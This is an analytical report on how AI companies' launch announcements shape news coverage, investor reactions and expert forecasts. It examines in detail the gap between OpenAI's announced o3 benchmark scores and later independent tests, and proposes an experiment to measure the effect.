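A university press release describes a paper that other scientists have usually reviewed, and journalists can check the release against it. AI companies often publish their test results in the same post that advertises the product, so a reporter writing on launch day may have nothing to check the claims against. This could make an AI announcement more influential than a health press release. TNW, for example, repeated OpenAI's mismatched comparison for GPT-6 Astra before examining the numbers.

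But readers can test some AI claims for themselves. Thousands of people can try a new chatbot within hours of its release, which isn't possible with a mouse experiment. The health studies also measured mistakes, such as treating a correlation as a cause, that have no close equivalent in a benchmark score. They are good evidence that journalists copy from press releases, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI.

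Companies get a lot of space in AI coverage. In the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the individual sources in the coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

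These counts from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, cover what journalists wrote about and whom they quoted, but not how often the articles were wrong or whether readers believed them. *The AI stories we tell* (2026), a report on a Reuters Institute event that March, describes continuing gaps in how journalists explain AI and investigate the companies behind it. That judgement comes from an expert discussion rather than a new count, so the 2018 percentages may be out of date.

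### Investors and the public

Share prices show that investors pay attention to AI launches. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies outperformed those in the less exposed ones by about 0.4% a day. But investors were responding to a product that anyone could try, so the result is little evidence of whether they believe promises.

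Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard is closer to a test of an announcement alone, because the public couldn't use Bard yet. In February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after reporters noticed a factual mistake in a Bard advertisement. But Google also gave a disappointing presentation that day, and Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the mistake.

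Companies lose market value when they admit missing a launch date. This is better evidence that investors believe promised dates, although it comes from a study of product launches in general. A share price also reflects expectations about sales, costs and competitors, so it can't show when investors expect an AI system to be able to do something.

There is even less evidence about the public. Few Americans named technology as the country's top problem even after a year full of AI announcements, but that question measures what people worry about most, not what they expect from AI. Someone who expects human-level AI next year could still think inflation is a bigger problem.

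### How a promise can help to make itself true

Sociologists who study expectations argue that promising a technology makes it more likely to arrive. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) sets out this view. A promise can attract money and staff, and it can persuade rivals to start similar projects for fear of falling behind.

Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that came true partly because people acted on it. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers and their suppliers then used the prediction as a shared schedule for their own work, since each expected the others to keep up.

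Something similar could happen in AI, because companies can spend investors' money on computing power and larger training runs. If a company's leader predicts rapid progress and the prediction raises $10 billion, the money may cause some of the progress. The forecast would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the leader understood the technology better than other people did.

A company's promise is most likely to help a project succeed when a lack of money is the main thing holding it back. Driverless car companies faced problems that money couldn't solve, and Cruise closed despite raising billions of dollars. A broken promise can make a project less likely to succeed if disappointed investors stop funding it.

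The effect of any single announcement is hard to measure. The Decoder suggested that results like o3's help AI companies attract investment. That is plausible, but investors also respond to sales, and OpenAI's sales were growing quickly at the time.

### What OpenAI announced and what it released

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. It announced the model with a demonstration and reported scores on two difficult benchmarks: FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are much easier for people than for AI.

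| Benchmark | Announced in December 2024 | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, in OpenAI's own test | About 10% in Epoch AI's test in April 2025; Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as its highest score for o3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computing | 75.7%, in ARC Prize's test | 41% on the low setting |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5%, in ARC Prize's test | 53% on the medium setting; too few answers on the high setting to give a score |

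The FrontierMath results differ partly because different people ran the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's evaluation, and suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or given it more computing power. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) adds that OpenAI tested a pre-release version.

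The change in problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Assuming the larger set of 290 problems included all of the original 180, o3 would still have scored about 16% (45 / 290) even if it had failed every new problem.

Scores for another OpenAI model, o3-mini, suggest that test conditions mattered a great deal. OpenAI reported over 32% for it, while Epoch AI's test gave 11%, according to the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. That gap is nearly threefold, slightly larger than the one for o3. Test conditions could therefore account for most of o3's drop, even if the two versions of o3 were equally good at mathematics. In November 2025, Epoch AI also began letting models read and write ten times as much text per problem. If it retested o3 after that change, the larger allowance could help explain the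 later score of 18.7%.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores are easier to interpret because ARC Prize ran the tests both times. For the 87.5% score, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize estimates that this cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person to solve one. For the 75.7% score, the model made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize couldn't say how much that had helped.

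OpenAI then released a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had adjusted this model for chat and other products, taught it to handle images and given it less computing power. OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the puzzles. "Low" also had a different meaning in April, when it referred to how long the model reasoned, so the rows in the table are only rough matches.

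On the high setting, the released o3 finished only 37 of the 100 puzzles and solved 82% of those. Its score is about 30% if the unfinished puzzles count as failures. The 82% is similar to the December result, but it overstates the model's performance because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

OpenAI's December scores overstated what customers would get in April, but this doesn't show that OpenAI made up a capability. ARC Prize had itself checked the scores on its benchmark, and models scored above 25% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own tests before the end of 2025.

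The FrontierMath score was harder to trust at the time. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and had access to most of the solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged in January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. A model that had learned the answers would probably have scored far more than 25%. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

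### How the announced score entered the forecasts

The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before the o3 announcement and others after. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they added o3 to the background information for respondents. They listed its FrontierMath score as 24%, slightly below OpenAI's figure because they were unsure what the test had cost, and marked the score as unconfirmed. The previous best score was 2%.

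The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10% among people who forecast before OpenAI's announcement and about 50% among those who forecast after it. The announcement made the first group's forecast out of date before 2025 began.

The people who answered in January were probably different from those who answered earlier, and they might have been more optimistic even without o3. AI Digest recruited volunteers through its mailing list and social media, and some well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in followers who agreed with them. Still, a change in who answered is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise, especially since the survey showed later respondents a new starting point.

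Some respondents also cited OpenAI's announced o3 score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, as a reason to expect scores near the maximum. By May, Binksmith and colleagues had decided not to count that score, because they believed OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. The median forecast for this benchmark was too high, while those for Cybench and OSWorld, for which the survey listed no o3 score, were too low. This is consistent with announced scores raising forecasts, but a few benchmarks can't establish a pattern, and faulty questions also held down the SWE-bench results.

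Faulty questions may have affected FrontierMath too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. Some of the errors may have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, so the forecasts made after the o3 announcement may have been too high by less than it seemed.

The announced score also makes progress during 2025 look slower than it was. The rise is about 17 points from OpenAI's starting measurement of 24% to Epoch AI's final measurement of 40.7%. It is between 22 and 31 points if Epoch AI's own scores for o3 are the starting point.

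Experts also cite company statements informally when they explain their forecasts. When the LEAP panel considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, members who thought it likely often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. The remark may have changed their minds, or they may have already expected success and cited it as support.

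### Forecasters also discount what companies claim

Many people doubted the o3 scores early on. A month after the announcement, Fortune (2025) told readers to scrutinise OpenAI's next release, because the company had paid for the benchmark behind one of its most impressive results. The forum post about FrontierMath advised forecasters not to change their views too much. The survey's organisers adjusted one of o3's scores and later rejected another.

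Traders on the forecasting site Manifold first expected too much of AI on FrontierMath, then too little. In *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a small market that closed on 12 February, 14 traders put a 59% chance on a score of at least 50%. By late October, traders in a larger market on the same question put a 57% chance on a score below 35%. The best score fell between those two ranges. Epoch AI's lower scores for o3 may have influenced the later traders. If so, independent tests can bring expectations down too far.

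Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, both in surveys of researchers and in tournaments. This suggests that exaggerated announcements were not the main influence on forecasters, because they would have made most forecasts too high. For Cybench, many respondents even expected companies to hide high scores.

Announcements may still affect forecasts despite that record, because an exaggerated claim can improve a forecast that would otherwise have been much too low. On FrontierMath, the typical error shrank from about 30 points to about 10. The same announcement would have made forecasts worse if people had already expected a score near 40%. Whether hype misleads forecasters therefore depends on both how exaggerated it is and what they already believed.

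### How to test the effect directly

To test this directly, researchers could ask people for a forecast before they see an announcement, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would read the company's post, another would read the post and the results of an independent test, and the third would read nothing new. Everyone would then forecast again. The third group is necessary because people sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice.

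Such a test would need only about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the announcement's effect, if forecasts of a benchmark score have a standard deviation of 25 points and the announcement raises them by 10 points on average. Finding out whether announcements make forecasts more accurate would be harder, because each announcement gives only a few results to check. Researchers would need to repeat the test with dozens of announcements from different companies, including some that turned out to be modest.

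News of a famous model spreads within hours, so the researchers would have to recruit people in advance or use announcements from little-known companies. LEAP is a more practical option because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey its panel repeatedly over three years. If the same people answered the same question shortly before and after a major announcement, any change in the forecasts couldn't be due to a change in who was answering. Researchers would still have to separate the announcement's effect from that of everything else that happened between the two surveys.
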